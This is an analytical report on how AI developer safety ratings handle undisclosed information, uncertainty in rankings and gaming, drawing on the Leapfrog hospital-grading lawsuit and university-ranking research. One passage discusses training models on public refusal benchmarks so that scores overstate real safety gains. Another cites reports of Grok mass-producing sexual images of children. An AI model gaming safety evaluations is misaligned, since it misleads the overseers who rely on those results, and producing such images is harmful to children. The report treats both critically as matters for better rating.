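There is a well-known argument that readers should assume the worst about a company that stays silent. It goes back to two economists, Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*. Applied to AI developers, it runs as follows:

1. Each developer knows how good its own practice is.
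2. It can prove this at no cost. It can stay silent, but it can't lie.
3. Readers know that it has the proof.
4. Every developer wants readers to think as well of it as possible.
5. Readers work out which developers would prefer to stay silent, and developers expect them to.
6. Therefore, every developer except the worst discloses, and readers can take silence as a sign of the worst.

Suppose a developer's practices are equally likely to deserve any whole-number rating from 1 to 5. If every developer stayed silent, readers would guess the average, 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by disclosing. Once they have, readers know that a silent developer has a 1, 2 or 3, and guess 2. Developers with a 3 then disclose as well, which lowers the guess to 1.5, and those with a 2 follow, leaving only developers with a 1, who have nothing to gain by disclosing.

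The second premise is the weakest for AI developers, because publishing details of a safeguard can help people get round it, and a written promise can expose a company to legal risk. Suppose disclosure harms a developer as much as losing 1.2 points of reputation. The 5 still discloses, and then the 4 does too, because 2.8 is better than the 2.5 that readers would otherwise guess. But the 3 would end up with 1.8 if it disclosed and gets 2 if it doesn't, so it stays silent. A silent developer could then be a 1, a 2 or a 3, and a rater who scored all three as 1 would be unfair to the 2 and the 3.

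The first premise is more likely to hold for practices than for test results. A company presumably knows whether it has a whistleblowing policy, but it may not know how dangerous its model is if it has never tested it.

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) tested the fifth premise in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. In their laboratory game, one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second player or stay silent, but couldn't misreport it. The second player then guessed the number, and earned more the more accurate the guess was. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, whatever the number was. If the argument were right about people, the first player would reveal every number except 1.

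Players tended to show high numbers and hide low ones. This often worked, because guessers weren't suspicious enough and on average guessed too high when they saw no number. The players who hid their numbers had a fairly accurate idea of what guessers would do. Guessers became more sceptical when they got repeated feedback on the true numbers.

A game with small stakes is only loosely comparable to a regulator reading a safety report. But readers of safety ratings rarely get the feedback that helped the guessers, because they seldom find out what a silent company was hiding. A rater who leaves a gap in the table and expects readers to draw their own conclusions will probably be too lenient on the silent company.

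### The Leapfrog case

The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that rates American hospitals, tried drawing that conclusion for its readers. It grades hospitals from A to F twice a year on 22 measures, using federal data and its own voluntary survey. Four of the measures that depend on the survey cover computerised prescribing, bar codes on medicines, specialist doctors in intensive care, and hand hygiene.

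Leapfrog used to grade hospitals that skipped the survey on their most recent scores. If a hospital had none, Leapfrog filled in the average for similar hospitals on three of the four measures. This gave hospitals that declined credit that others had earned. To stop this, in the fall of 2024 Leapfrog began giving hospitals with no score from the previous two rounds the "Limited Achievement" score on each measure, which was 15, 25, 5 and 15 out of 100. It also left out three other survey measures for these hospitals and spread their weight over the rest, which raised the combined weight of the four filled-in scores from 24% to 31% of the total grade.

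Five Florida hospitals owned by Tenet Healthcare stopped answering Leapfrog's survey during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their grades dropped from three Cs and two Ds in spring 2024 to two Ds and three Fs that fall. The hospitals sued, and on March 6, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2026) ruled that Leapfrog's method was unfair and deceptive under the state's consumer protection law.

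The judge, Donald Middlebrooks, found no good evidence that the low scores were close to the truth. The five hospitals scored 370 out of 400 on the four measures when they last took part, in 2021, but received 60 under the new rule. The average participant in spring 2025 scored 362, and no participant had the lowest score on all four measures. Leapfrog argued that hospitals decline to take part to hide poor safety, but neither it nor its expert had tested this. Its chief executive, Leah Binder, testified that the survey takes two weeks of staff time, which is reason enough for a busy hospital to skip it.

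Middlebrooks also objected to how Leapfrog presented the grades. Leapfrog told the public on its website that a grade shows how well a hospital does on safety, "not whether they complete the Leapfrog Survey". A marketing professor testified that it took 23 clicks to reach the footnote about assigned scores, and only about 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the document that explained the method. Patrick Romano, one of Leapfrog's own advisers, had earlier written to colleagues that if the aim was to penalise hospitals that didn't take part, "you might as well do so in a clear and unmistakable manner".

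The rule seems to have increased participation, which went from 73% to 79% after the change. Middlebrooks found no evidence that the rule had made patients safer.

It is less clear whether the four scores changed the hospitals' grades. Leapfrog's expert left the scores out, moved their weight to the other measures, and found that the grades didn't change. The hospitals' expert instead gave the hospitals average scores on all the missing survey measures and came to a different conclusion. The judge said the evidence didn't settle the question, though he thought it more likely that the low scores had done harm. In an interview for Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog ordered to remove safety grades for 5 Tenet hospitals*, Binder said that filling in scores is common among raters and that every member of the expert panel had supported the change.

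The judge ordered Leapfrog to withdraw three rounds of grades for the five hospitals and to tell paying licensees that a court had found them deceptive and unfair. Leapfrog may not grade these hospitals again by any method that fills in values they didn't supply, uses different weights for hospitals that decline the survey, or otherwise lowers a grade for declining. Leapfrog went further than the order required and stopped grading any hospital that skips the survey. That left about 450 hospitals without a grade in spring 2026, according to WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades*.

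### The appeal and a second lawsuit

That June 2026 WUSF headline is misleading. The "appeal" was a request that Middlebrooks reconsider his own ruling, and he rejected it himself, as Twenter (2026) reported in *Leapfrog's bid to undo safety grade ruling rejected, $10.5M fee fight deferred*. Leapfrog had argued that its grades are protected opinion, that the order is a prior restraint (a ban on speech before it occurs), and that the court needed to find "actual malice", which in American law means that a speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

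The appeal itself is still open. Leapfrog filed a precautionary notice of appeal on April 30, according to papers attached to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Civil Docketing Notice* (2026), but the notice could take effect only after Middlebrooks dealt with the request before him. The Leapfrog Group (2026) filed its opening brief on September 10. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the hospitals until November 13 to respond and Leapfrog until December 18 to reply, so the two sides had not finished their written arguments in early December.

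The appeal centres on free speech. Binder (2026), in *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder*, warned that the ruling puts ratings "from Amazon to Experian to Moody's to Yelp" at risk. Large news organisations have backed Leapfrog because they see a threat to the press, according to Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute*. Their concern is reasonable, because Middlebrooks decided that hospitals, and not only patients, could count as consumers of the grades, and a rated company that dislikes its rating might use the same reasoning to sue.

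In November 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought a separate case against Leapfrog and Binder. The state alleges that they misled consumers by giving the lowest possible scores, without supporting data, to hospitals that declined the survey (Gay, 2026, *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades*). It also disputes Leapfrog's claim that its ratings were peer-reviewed (Mayer, 2026, *Florida AG sues Leapfrog, says misleading hospital safety grades influenced patients' care*).

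### What the ruling means for AI raters

The March ruling is one trial judge's reading of one state's law, and the appeals court may overturn it. The order protects five hospitals. It doesn't mean that raters need permission from the companies they grade, and Middlebrooks accepted that filling in missing values "may be a sound methodology as a general matter".

The AI raters are also in a better position than Leapfrog was. The Future of Life Institute openly lists its survey as an indicator, while Leapfrog told the public that completing its survey didn't matter. SaferAI claims to score only documents. These raters were not selling licences to their grades, a practice Middlebrooks treated as a possible motive for Leapfrog. Two weeks of staff time is a weaker excuse for not taking part for a company that builds leading AI models than for a hospital in a pandemic.

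But if a court ever applied the same terms to the Future of Life Institute, the institute would have to drop its survey indicator, because it lowers a developer's grade for failing to supply information. Even leaving out the missing items and reweighting the others could be a problem, since the order also forbids using different weights for those who decline to supply information.

Whatever happens on appeal, raters can learn from Leapfrog's failure to test its assumption. The AI Safety Index allows a rough test of that assumption for AI developers, because its Current Harms domain depends heavily on benchmark results, which raters can get without a developer's help. By our calculation from the printed letter grades, the five developers that answered the survey average 1.82 in that domain and the four that didn't average 0.60. This is some evidence that developers that don't answer tend to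 have worse safety, but it is far from a rule, since there are only nine companies, and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer, has a better grade than Meta, which did.

### Filling the gap

Suppose a rater gives equal weight to four indicators, each scored from 0 to 100. One developer, Alder, discloses everything and scores 70, 60, 50 and 40, an average of 55. Another, Birch, scores 80 and 60 on the first two indicators and refuses to answer on the other two, where developers that did answer average 45.

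| Treatment of the two missing scores | Birch's result | When hiding a score pays |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out and reweight the rest | 70 | When it is below the developer's own average on the rest |
| Fill in the average of its peers | 57.5 | When it is below the peer average |
| Score them as zero | 35 | Never |
| Print "not disclosed" and give no total | None | When the developer expects a poor total |
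| Give the lowest and highest possible totals | 35 to 85 | Depends on which end readers look at |

If Birch's hidden scores are both 20, its true average is 45, ten points below Alder's. Leaving the items out or filling in the peer average puts Birch ahead of Alder, so Birch gains by not answering. Scoring the gaps as zero is the only method in the table that gives a single number and never rewards hiding a score. However, if the hidden scores are both 90, Birch's true average is 80, and scoring them as zero understates it by 45 points. Middlebrooks thought that even a zero would wrongly suggest that a hospital had performed poorly, when all anyone knew was that it hadn't taken part.

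Withholding the total score avoids a false number but lets the worst companies escape a grade. Leapfrog now refuses to grade hospitals that skip its survey. If the Future of Life Institute had done the same with AI developers, its Summer 2026 Index would have lost all three of its failing grades.

Reporting a range is the most honest of these methods. Birch's total could be anywhere from (80 + 60 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 35 to (80 + 60 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 85. Alder's 55 falls within that range, so the evidence doesn't show which company is better. Birch can settle the matter by providing the missing information. The range is as wide as the combined weight of the missing indicators, here 50 points, and any outside evidence about them narrows it. If a court case revealed that Birch scores no more than 30 on one of them, the top of the range would fall to 67.5.

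The rater still has to decide how to sort the table. Sorting by the middle of the range gives every missing item 50 points, which rewards developers for withholding anything that would score lower. Sorting by the lower end gives developers the same incentive to disclose as scoring gaps as zero, while making a more modest claim, since "at least 35" is true whatever Birch's missing evidence would show.

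Ranges can also show which results don't depend on the missing evidence. If reviewers of the AI Safety Index had known nothing about governance at the four developers that skipped the survey, each might deserve anything from an F to an A+ in that domain. Their overall scores could then be as high as 1.47 for Alibaba Cloud, 1.37 for xAI, 1.19 for DeepSeek and 1.05 for Mistral (calculated here). Any of them might belong above Z.ai, at 0.88, and Alibaba Cloud and xAI might also belong above Meta, at 1.32. None could come close to Google DeepMind's 2.01, so the top three places don't depend on the missing governance evidence. The true ranges are narrower, because reviewers did have some public evidence.

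A range doesn't show why evidence is missing, so the rater should also mark each gap as "confirmed absent", "not published" or "declined to answer". Only a confirmed absence should count as a measured zero. The Future of Life Institute could also remove its survey indicator from the safety score and report participation in a separate column, as its summary table already does. Companies would then no longer lose safety marks just for not completing the institute's own survey, but they would still have a reason to respond, because good answers raise their grades in other domains.

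## Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis: which ranks can be trusted

Birch's range of 35 to 85 accounts only for uncertainty about the missing evidence. The rater also chose the indicators, scale, weights and formula, and an equally careful rater might have chosen each differently. Sensitivity analysis recomputes the scores under other defensible choices to see which results hold. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed making it part of building a composite score.

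### Many versions of one ranking

The procedure has five steps:

1. List every choice that a reasonable rater could have made differently (which indicators to include, how to normalise them, how to weight and combine them, what to do about missing data), with the options for each.
2. Pick one option for each choice at random.
3. Recalculate every developer's score and rank.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
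5. Report each developer's range of ranks and how often each rank came up.

This is called a Monte Carlo analysis. If there are only a few options, the rater can calculate every combination instead of drawing at random.

The letter grades printed in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index are enough for a small sensitivity analysis with three choices. The rater can use all six domains or leave out any one of them, which makes seven options. The rater can weight the domains equally or by their number of indicators, and can take the ordinary mean of the grades or average their square roots and square the result, which penalises low grades more. These choices give 7 × 2 × 2 = 28 versions of the ranking. In the table, calculated for this report, tied developers share the higher place.

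| Developer | Place on the printed letters | Range over 28 versions | Versions in which it keeps its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 28 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 28 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 5 | 5 to 6 | 24 |
| Z.ai | 6 | 5 to 7 | 20 |
| xAI | 7 | 5 to 8 | 22 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 7 to 8 | 26 |
| Mistral | 9 | 8 to 9 | 24 |

The top four keep their ranks in every version, although Meta nearly loses its place. If the rater leaves out Risk Assessment, weights by number of indicators and takes the ordinary mean, Meta leads Alibaba Cloud by only 1.01 to 1.00. xAI moves the most, from fifth in the four versions without Current Harms to eighth in two others.

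The counts in the last column depend on which versions are included, so they can't be read as probabilities that a rank is the lab's true rank. xAI is seventh in 22 of 28 versions (79%), but adding more versions without Current Harms would lower that figure without any new evidence about xAI. The range shows only whether choosing another version from this list would have changed xAI's rank.

### Which choice matters most

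The next step is to find out which choice causes the movement. The usual tools are Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For a choice X and a result Y, such as xAI's rank, the first-order index is:

first-order index of X = variance of (average Y for each option of X) / variance of Y

Paruolo and colleagues used the same formula to measure how much influence each indicator has. Here it measures the influence of the rater's choices.

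The index for the choice of domains is based on xAI's average rank across the four versions that share each option. This average is 5 without Current Harms, 7.25 without Risk Assessment, 7.25 without Safety Frameworks, and 7 for each of the other four options. The variance of these seven averages is 0.543 and the variance of all 28 ranks is 0.597, so the index is 0.543 / 0.597, or 91%. The indices for the weights and the formula are about 1% each.

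These shares add up to 93%. The other 7% comes from interactions, where one choice matters only in combination with others. xAI falls to eighth only if the rater weights by number of indicators, uses square roots, and also leaves out either Risk Assessment or Safety Frameworks. The total index includes interactions:

total index of X = 1 − variance of (average Y for each combination of the other choices) / variance of Y

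The total index is 97% for the choice of domains and 6% each for the weights and the formula. Total indices can add up to more than 100% because an interaction between choices counts towards the index of each choice involved.

Changing one assumption at a time would not have shown xAI in eighth place. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates how well countries and the European Union are prepared for the possibility of sentient AI, changed its weights and its formula separately. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.995 with the original under equal weights and 0.982 under a geometric mean. The top two and bottom two stayed in place, but Italy fell from 24th to 29th under the geometric mean because it scored 5 for professional readiness and 55 for its research environment. A correlation close to 1 for the whole table therefore doesn't show that each country's rank is stable.

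Sobol indices also depend on which options the analysis includes. Weights look unimportant for xAI partly because the example allowed only two sets of weights. Leaving out a domain is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so a rater who varied the weight of Current Harms from zero to a half would have found that weights matter a great deal.

### Rickety university rankings

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre applied this method to the two best-known world university rankings, the Shanghai ranking and that of the Times Higher Education Supplement (THES). Saisana and D'Hombres (2008), in *Higher Education Rankings*, compared 88 universities that did well in both. They recalculated each ranking in 70 ways, varying three things:

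- **Indicators:** all six, or any five.
- **Weights:** the original ones, equal ones, ones from a statistical model, or ones chosen separately for each university to show it at its best.
- **Formula:** adding the weighted scores, multiplying them, or a Borda count, which uses only a university's place on each indicator.

In the THES ranking, 59 of the 88 universities had a range of at least 22 places, a quarter of the table, even without the most extreme 10% of results. The University of Basel was 68th among the 88 but could have been anywhere from 25th to 83rd. Harvard, Oxford and Cambridge stayed in the top five in more than 80% of the versions of the ranking.

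Making the weights equal in the THES ranking, with all six indicators kept, moved half the universities by up to six places and the most affected tenth by at least 17. The ranking is therefore sensitive even if we exclude versions that drop an indicator, which a publisher could object are not fair alternatives. Leaving out the ratio of teachers to students, for example, moved the typical university eight places, but that ratio was the main measure of teaching, and a ranking without it arguably measures something else.

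*Rickety numbers* (Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli, 2011) extended the work to the full 2008 rankings, and *Fallacies of rankings and ratings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) summarises the results. The published rank fell outside the 99% interval from the simulations for 54 of 503 universities in the Shanghai ranking and 250 of 400 in the THES. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was ninth in the THES, but it took that position in only 13% of the simulations, and its plausible range was 4th to 35th. The University of California, San Francisco was 18th in the Shanghai ranking but could have been from 6th to 100th.

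Saisana and colleagues found that the rankings don't support conclusions about individual universities or countries, but that comparisons between large regions, such as Europe and the United States, are more reliable. This is probably because a region's result doesn't depend on the exact rank of any one university.

The stability at the top is common. In *Modeling the variability of rankings*, Hall and Miller note that a few leading institutions often keep their exact ranks even when the data are extensively revised and many newcomers join. This is probably because leaders tend to have larger gaps between their scores. The AI Safety Index fits this explanation. Each of the top four developers is at least 0.27 of a point ahead of the next, while those ranked fifth to ninth all lie within 0.55 of a point of one another.

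### Dominance

A simpler test, which needs no simulation, is to check the table of domain scores for dominance. One developer dominates another if it scores at least as well in every domain and better in at least one. The second developer then cannot rank ahead under any set of weights, or under any other formula in which a better domain score never lowers the total.

On the printed letter grades, Anthropic dominates OpenAI, OpenAI dominates Google DeepMind, and DeepMind dominates Meta. One developer dominates the other in 31 of the 36 possible pairs among the nine developers (calculated here). The exceptions are Meta paired with Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, and xAI paired with Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. In all five, Meta (D-) or xAI (F) has the lower grade in Current Harms but the higher grade in at least one other domain.

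When neither company dominates the other, a rater can calculate how far the weights would have to move to reverse their order. Seth, Foster and McGillivray (2021), in *Weighting and comparison robustness with composite indicators*, examine this question for international indices in general. If the other five domains share the remaining weight equally, Current Harms would have to count for 39% of the total before Alibaba Cloud passed Meta, and 44% before Z.ai did (calculated here). Few people would give it that much weight, so Meta's fourth place is fairly robust to disagreement about the weights.

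Because the letter grades are rounded, one company can dominate another on the letters but not on the underlying scores. Alibaba Cloud dominates Z.ai on the letters but ranks below it on the published scores. Rounding also affects the comparison for first place between Anthropic and OpenAI. Both have a C+ for Risk Assessment, but the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI leads in that domain, so Anthropic does not dominate OpenAI on the unrounded scores.

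This matters little unless a rater gives most of the weight to Risk Assessment. If the institute rounds domain scores down, as it does overall scores, two developers with a C+ are less than 0.4 of a point apart. Even if OpenAI led by that much on Risk Assessment, the domain would need a weight of about 57%, with the other domains sharing the rest equally, for OpenAI to rank first (calculated here).

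The boundary between third and fourth place is the most secure. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each have a higher letter grade than any of the other six developers in every domain. If the institute rounds down, the decimal scores hidden by the letters cannot reverse that order.

xAI's position is much less secure. If the rater drops Current Harms, xAI rises from seventh to fifth on the letters, with 0.54 to Alibaba Cloud's 0.48 and Z.ai's 0.34. Dropping any other single domain doesn't help it. But again the decimals could change the result. By our calculation from the published totals, xAI's average over the other five domains could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.78, Alibaba Cloud's from 0.64 to 0.70, and Z.ai's from 0.66 to 0.72. xAI is certain to come fifth only if the score behind its F in Current Harms is below about 0.3. The institute could settle this by publishing the domain scores.

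The domain still belongs in the rating. Reviewers gave xAI an F there after reports that its model Grok had mass-produced sexual images of children, which a safety rating should surely count. But readers should know that xAI's place below the two Chinese companies depends on that one domain.

### Would another panel agree?

The analysis so far treats the grades as correct, but different experts might have given different ones. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how closely its seven reviewers agreed in the domains they graded.

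We can still estimate the effect of disagreement by assuming how large it is. Suppose the reviewers' grades for a developer in one domain have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is between one and two letter steps. The standard error, which is how much the average grade would typically vary between panels, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of reviewers. With seven reviewers it is 0.5 / √7 = 0.19, and with three it is 0.29. A developer that scored 2.2 in a domain with seven reviewers could therefore easily have scored 2.0 or 2.4 with another seven, which is the difference between a C and a C+.

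The overall score is steadier because errors in the six domains partly cancel out. If those errors are independent, the overall score has a standard error of 0.19 / √6, or 0.08. The difference between two developers' overall scores has a standard error of 0.11, because both scores contain error.

Statisticians have long wanted league tables to show this kind of uncertainty. Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter argued for this in school and hospital rankings in 1996, and in 2024 Magne Mogstad and colleagues published a method for calculating confidence intervals for ranks. The basic idea is to compare each developer with every other and count how many are clearly ahead of it and how many clearly behind. If two of its eight rivals are clearly ahead and five clearly behind, it ranks third or fourth.

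Nine developers make 36 pairs, so the test for calling two developers clearly different has to be strict. With the usual threshold of about two standard errors, one or two pairs would seem to differ by chance even if all nine developers were equally good. A cautious threshold for 36 comparisons is 3.2 standard errors. The table shows this report's calculations, which apply that threshold to the published overall scores, assuming a standard deviation of 0.5 and independent errors.

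| Developer | Published rank | Interval with seven reviewers per domain | Interval with three reviewers per domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 4 to 6 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 5 to 7 | 4 to 8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 5 to 7 | 4 to 8 |
| xAI | 7 | 5 to 9 | 5 to 9 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 7 to 9 | 5 to 9 |
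| Mistral | 9 | 7 to 9 | 7 to 9 |

OpenAI came second in all 28 versions of the ranking, but here it can't be separated from DeepMind even with seven reviewers. Its lead over DeepMind is consistent across domains, so it holds under any weights, but it is small enough that another panel might not have found it. The top three can be separated from the other six in both columns.

The assumption of independent errors is probably too optimistic. A reviewer who thinks highly of Anthropic may grade it too high in every domain, and averaging the domains doesn't cancel such errors. A reviewer who is equally harsh on every lab lowers all the scores but keeps their order, so this kind of harshness distorts the letter grades more than the ranks. The institute also picked the experts rather than sampling them at random, so the intervals can only indicate what a similar panel might have done.

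The institute could replace the assumed 0.5 with real figures by publishing the number of grades and their standard deviation for each developer and domain, which wouldn't reveal who gave which grade. It could also draw a new panel from the actual grades in each run of a Monte Carlo analysis, so that the results reflect disagreement among reviewers as well as uncertainty about weights and formulas.

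### Reviewers who know the last ranking

Reviewers can also agree for a bad reason, such as having all seen the previous results. People who have seen a number tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In the classic experiment, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then guessed what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%.

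Bowman and Bastedo (2010), in *Anchoring effects in world university rankings*, looked for the same effect in the first three years of the THES ranking, which began in 2004. Academics' opinions made up 40% of a university's score, with each respondent listing up to 30 leading universities in their field. Bowman and Bastedo tested whether a university's overall rank in one year predicted its reputation among academics in a later year, after accounting for the reputation it already had. The published reputation scores pooled answers from several years, so the researchers first had to estimate the score from each year's new answers. For example, a university with a reputation score of 70 in 2004 and a pooled score of 75 in 2005 must have scored about 80 in the 2005 survey alone.

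Among 197 universities, those ranked one standard deviation better in 2004 had reputations 0.35 standard deviations higher in 2005 and 0.20 higher in 2006. The 2005 ranking had almost no effect on reputation in 2006, with a coefficient of 0.01. Reputation in 2004 didn't predict a better overall rank later, which makes it less likely that rank and reputation were simply rising together. The first ranking seems to have set academics' opinions of which universities were good.

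Another explanation is that academics learned something true from the first ranking, which also included citations and staffing. They would then have had no reason to change their minds again a year later. Even if this is right, the 2005 survey was no longer independent evidence about universities, because it partly repeated the 2004 ranking.

Anchoring could also affect AI safety panels. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index know which company they are grading, the earlier grades are public, and six of the seven reviewers were on the previous panel. Their task differs from the THES survey because they read detailed evidence in each domain instead of naming companies from memory. But Bowman and Bastedo cite studies in which anchors also swayed judges and estate agents, so expertise doesn't fully protect against anchoring. There is no direct evidence of anchoring on this panel, and any effect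 doesn't prevent all movement, since Meta rose two places in this edition and xAI fell three.

Hiding the companies' names would do little to stop reviewers anchoring on earlier grades, because an expert would recognise most of the companies from their safety frameworks. It could work for narrower material, such as the text of a whistleblowing policy. A rater could also recruit a few new reviewers for each edition, ask them not to look at earlier grades, and compare their grades with those of the returning reviewers. If the returning reviewers' grades were consistently closer to last year's, that would suggest anchoring.

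### A stable ranking of the wrong thing

The most serious objection to sensitivity analysis is that it can make a badly designed rating look trustworthy. It tests how ranks change when a rater combines the indicators differently, but a poor set of indicators may produce the same ranks however they are combined. Saisana and D'Hombres state that judging whether the indicators measure university excellence was beyond the scope of their study.

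The two university rankings show how this can mislead. The Shanghai ranking was more stable than the THES, probably in part because its indicators overlap heavily. But it measures only research, so its steadier ranks don't show a student where the teaching is good. The THES was at least meant to measure teaching, and its ranks moved so much partly because its indicators gave conflicting results.

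Reusing the same evidence can also hide a bias in how it was collected. Research on 155 universities, described in Wonkhe, found that rankings based on a single source of publication data were less reliable for middle and lower-ranked universities outside the traditional English-language centres. Reweighting that data wouldn't reveal the problem. Similarly, if a rater of AI labs missed documents that a developer had published only in Chinese, the developer would score too low in every version of the ranking.

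For AI labs, the most likely bias shared by all domains is towards openness. If every domain partly rewards publishing documents, a developer that publishes more than its rivals could dominate them all and come first in all 28 versions, even if its practices were no better. The domains of the AI Safety Index are strongly correlated. This could mean that some developers are better at everything or that all the domains partly measure the habit of publishing, and dominance doesn't show which.

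A rater can reduce the risk by including quite different sets of indicators among the options, such as one with only test results and another with only written commitments. For example, DeepMind stays ahead of Meta in all 28 versions, but SaferAI, which scored only the companies' written frameworks, put Meta ahead by a point.

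## Gaming and improvement: how a rating changes what developers do

Sensitivity analysis varies the formula and holds the evidence fixed. But developers produce most of the evidence, and once they know what earns marks, they can produce more of it. Raters want this up to a point, because the pressure that the Future of Life Institute hopes to create only works if companies change something to score better. However, not all of the changes that raise a lab's score make it safer.

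### Where gaming begins

A developer can raise its score by improving the practice being rated, or by gaming, which raises the score without improving the practice. Giving outside testers more time is an improvement even if the developer's only motive is to overtake a rival. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) warns against treating every effort to raise a score as gaming, since some of it is what the evaluator hoped for. It quotes the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven ways in which teachers prepare pupils for a test, from working more effectively to coaching and cheating. Supporters of high-stakes tests want only the first three, which all involve more or better teaching.

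Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose Birch has had a good whistleblowing policy for years and now puts it on its website. The Future of Life Institute has separate indicators for how open a developer is about its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Birch has improved on the first because it is now more open. Its grade for the quality of the policy may also rise, although the policy hasn't changed. The old grade was too low for lack of evidence and the new one is more accurate, so this rise isn't gaming either. But the higher grade doesn't mean that Birch now protects its employees better.

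Now suppose that Birch has no policy, and its lawyers write one straight from the rater's scoring guide. On the day they publish it, a score for practice would rise even though nothing inside the company has changed. If, a year later, employees are using the new reporting channel and managers are acting on what they hear, the policy is an improvement, whatever the reason for writing it. If nobody at Birch ever looks at it again, the higher score was gaming. A rater can't tell from the document which will happen, so it has to check again later. This is less of a problem for a rating that claims to measure only commitments, because Birch did make the commitment.

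Training a model on the rater's benchmark often combines gaming and improvement. The Current Harms domain of the AI Safety Index uses public benchmarks, including two from Stanford University. If a developer trains its model to refuse the exact requests in such a test, the model may still comply when a user words them differently. Training on a wide range of harmful requests may produce refusals that carry over to new ones. A rater can separate the two effects by testing the model on new questions. Suppose training raises refusals from 70% to 95% on the public set, but only from 70% to 80% on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. The public set then overstates the 10-point improvement by 15 points. The developer may not have intended this, since copies of public benchmarks can end up in training data unnoticed.

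### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), a reposted account of the phrase's origin, the economist Charles Goodhart recalls how statistical relationships that central banks relied on broke down in the early 1970s. The breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked, as a humorous aside, that any observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

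*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) notes that Goodhart's law is best known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This version is too strong, because a measure can get worse and still be worth using. Goodhart's own wording is narrower and concerns a relationship between two things. Before anyone rated AI developers, those with detailed safety frameworks may well have been the more careful ones. Once detail earns marks, careless developers have a reason to add it too, so the relationship between detail and care weakens, though it needn't vanish.

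Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, describes a second kind of damage. The more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Campbell mentioned factories in planned economies. If officials judged a nail factory by the weight of its output, it made the largest nails it could, and if they counted nails, it made the smallest. The country got the wrong nails even when the factory reported its output accurately. Birch's trick of dropping two safety tests is similar, because it would raise the published share to an accurate 100% while making the testing worse.

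### A model with two indicators

A small model shows how gaming can put the wrong developer first. Each developer chooses an amount of real effort, e, such as testing its models properly, and an amount of cosmetic effort, g, such as making its documents look more thorough than the work behind them. The rater has two indicators. The document indicator equals e + g, because a reader can't tell the two apart on paper. The audited indicator, which relies on someone checking inside the company, equals e alone. If documents have a weight of w and the audit has the rest, the score is:

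score = w(e + g) + (1 − w)e = e + wg

Effort gets more expensive the more of it a developer makes, so real effort costs c_e × e² / 2 and cosmetic effort c_g × g² / 2. Each developer maximises its score minus these costs. One more unit of real effort always adds 1 to the score, because it raises both indicators and the weights sum to 1. One more unit of cosmetic effort adds only w. A developer stops when the next unit would cost more than it adds, which gives:

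e = 1 / c_e and g = w / c_g

Developer A finds real effort easier than Developer B does (c_e is 4 for A and 5 for B), so A puts in more of it. Developer B is better at making cosmetic changes (c_g is 1 for A and 0.5 for B).

| Developer | Document weight | Real effort | Cosmetic effort | Document indicator | Audited indicator | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
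| B | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

With equal weights, B scores much higher than A, although A does more real work. When documents count for only 20%, A leads by a hundredth of a point. The order switches at a document weight of about 22%, so a rater who chose 25% would still wrongly rank B first. Lowering the weight to 20% also cuts both scores sharply, even though neither company's real work has changed. A journalist comparing the two editions might report that both companies had become less safe.

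B leads because it can polish its documents with less effort than A. If polishing took both labs the same effort, they would inflate their scores by the same amount and A would lead at every weight.

### When documents and safety work compete for staff

In this model, polishing documents takes nothing away from real work, but at an actual company the same people may do both. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for the same time, a bigger reward for one draws effort away from the rest. For example, a teacher paid by pupils' test scores has less reason to spend time on anything the test leaves out.

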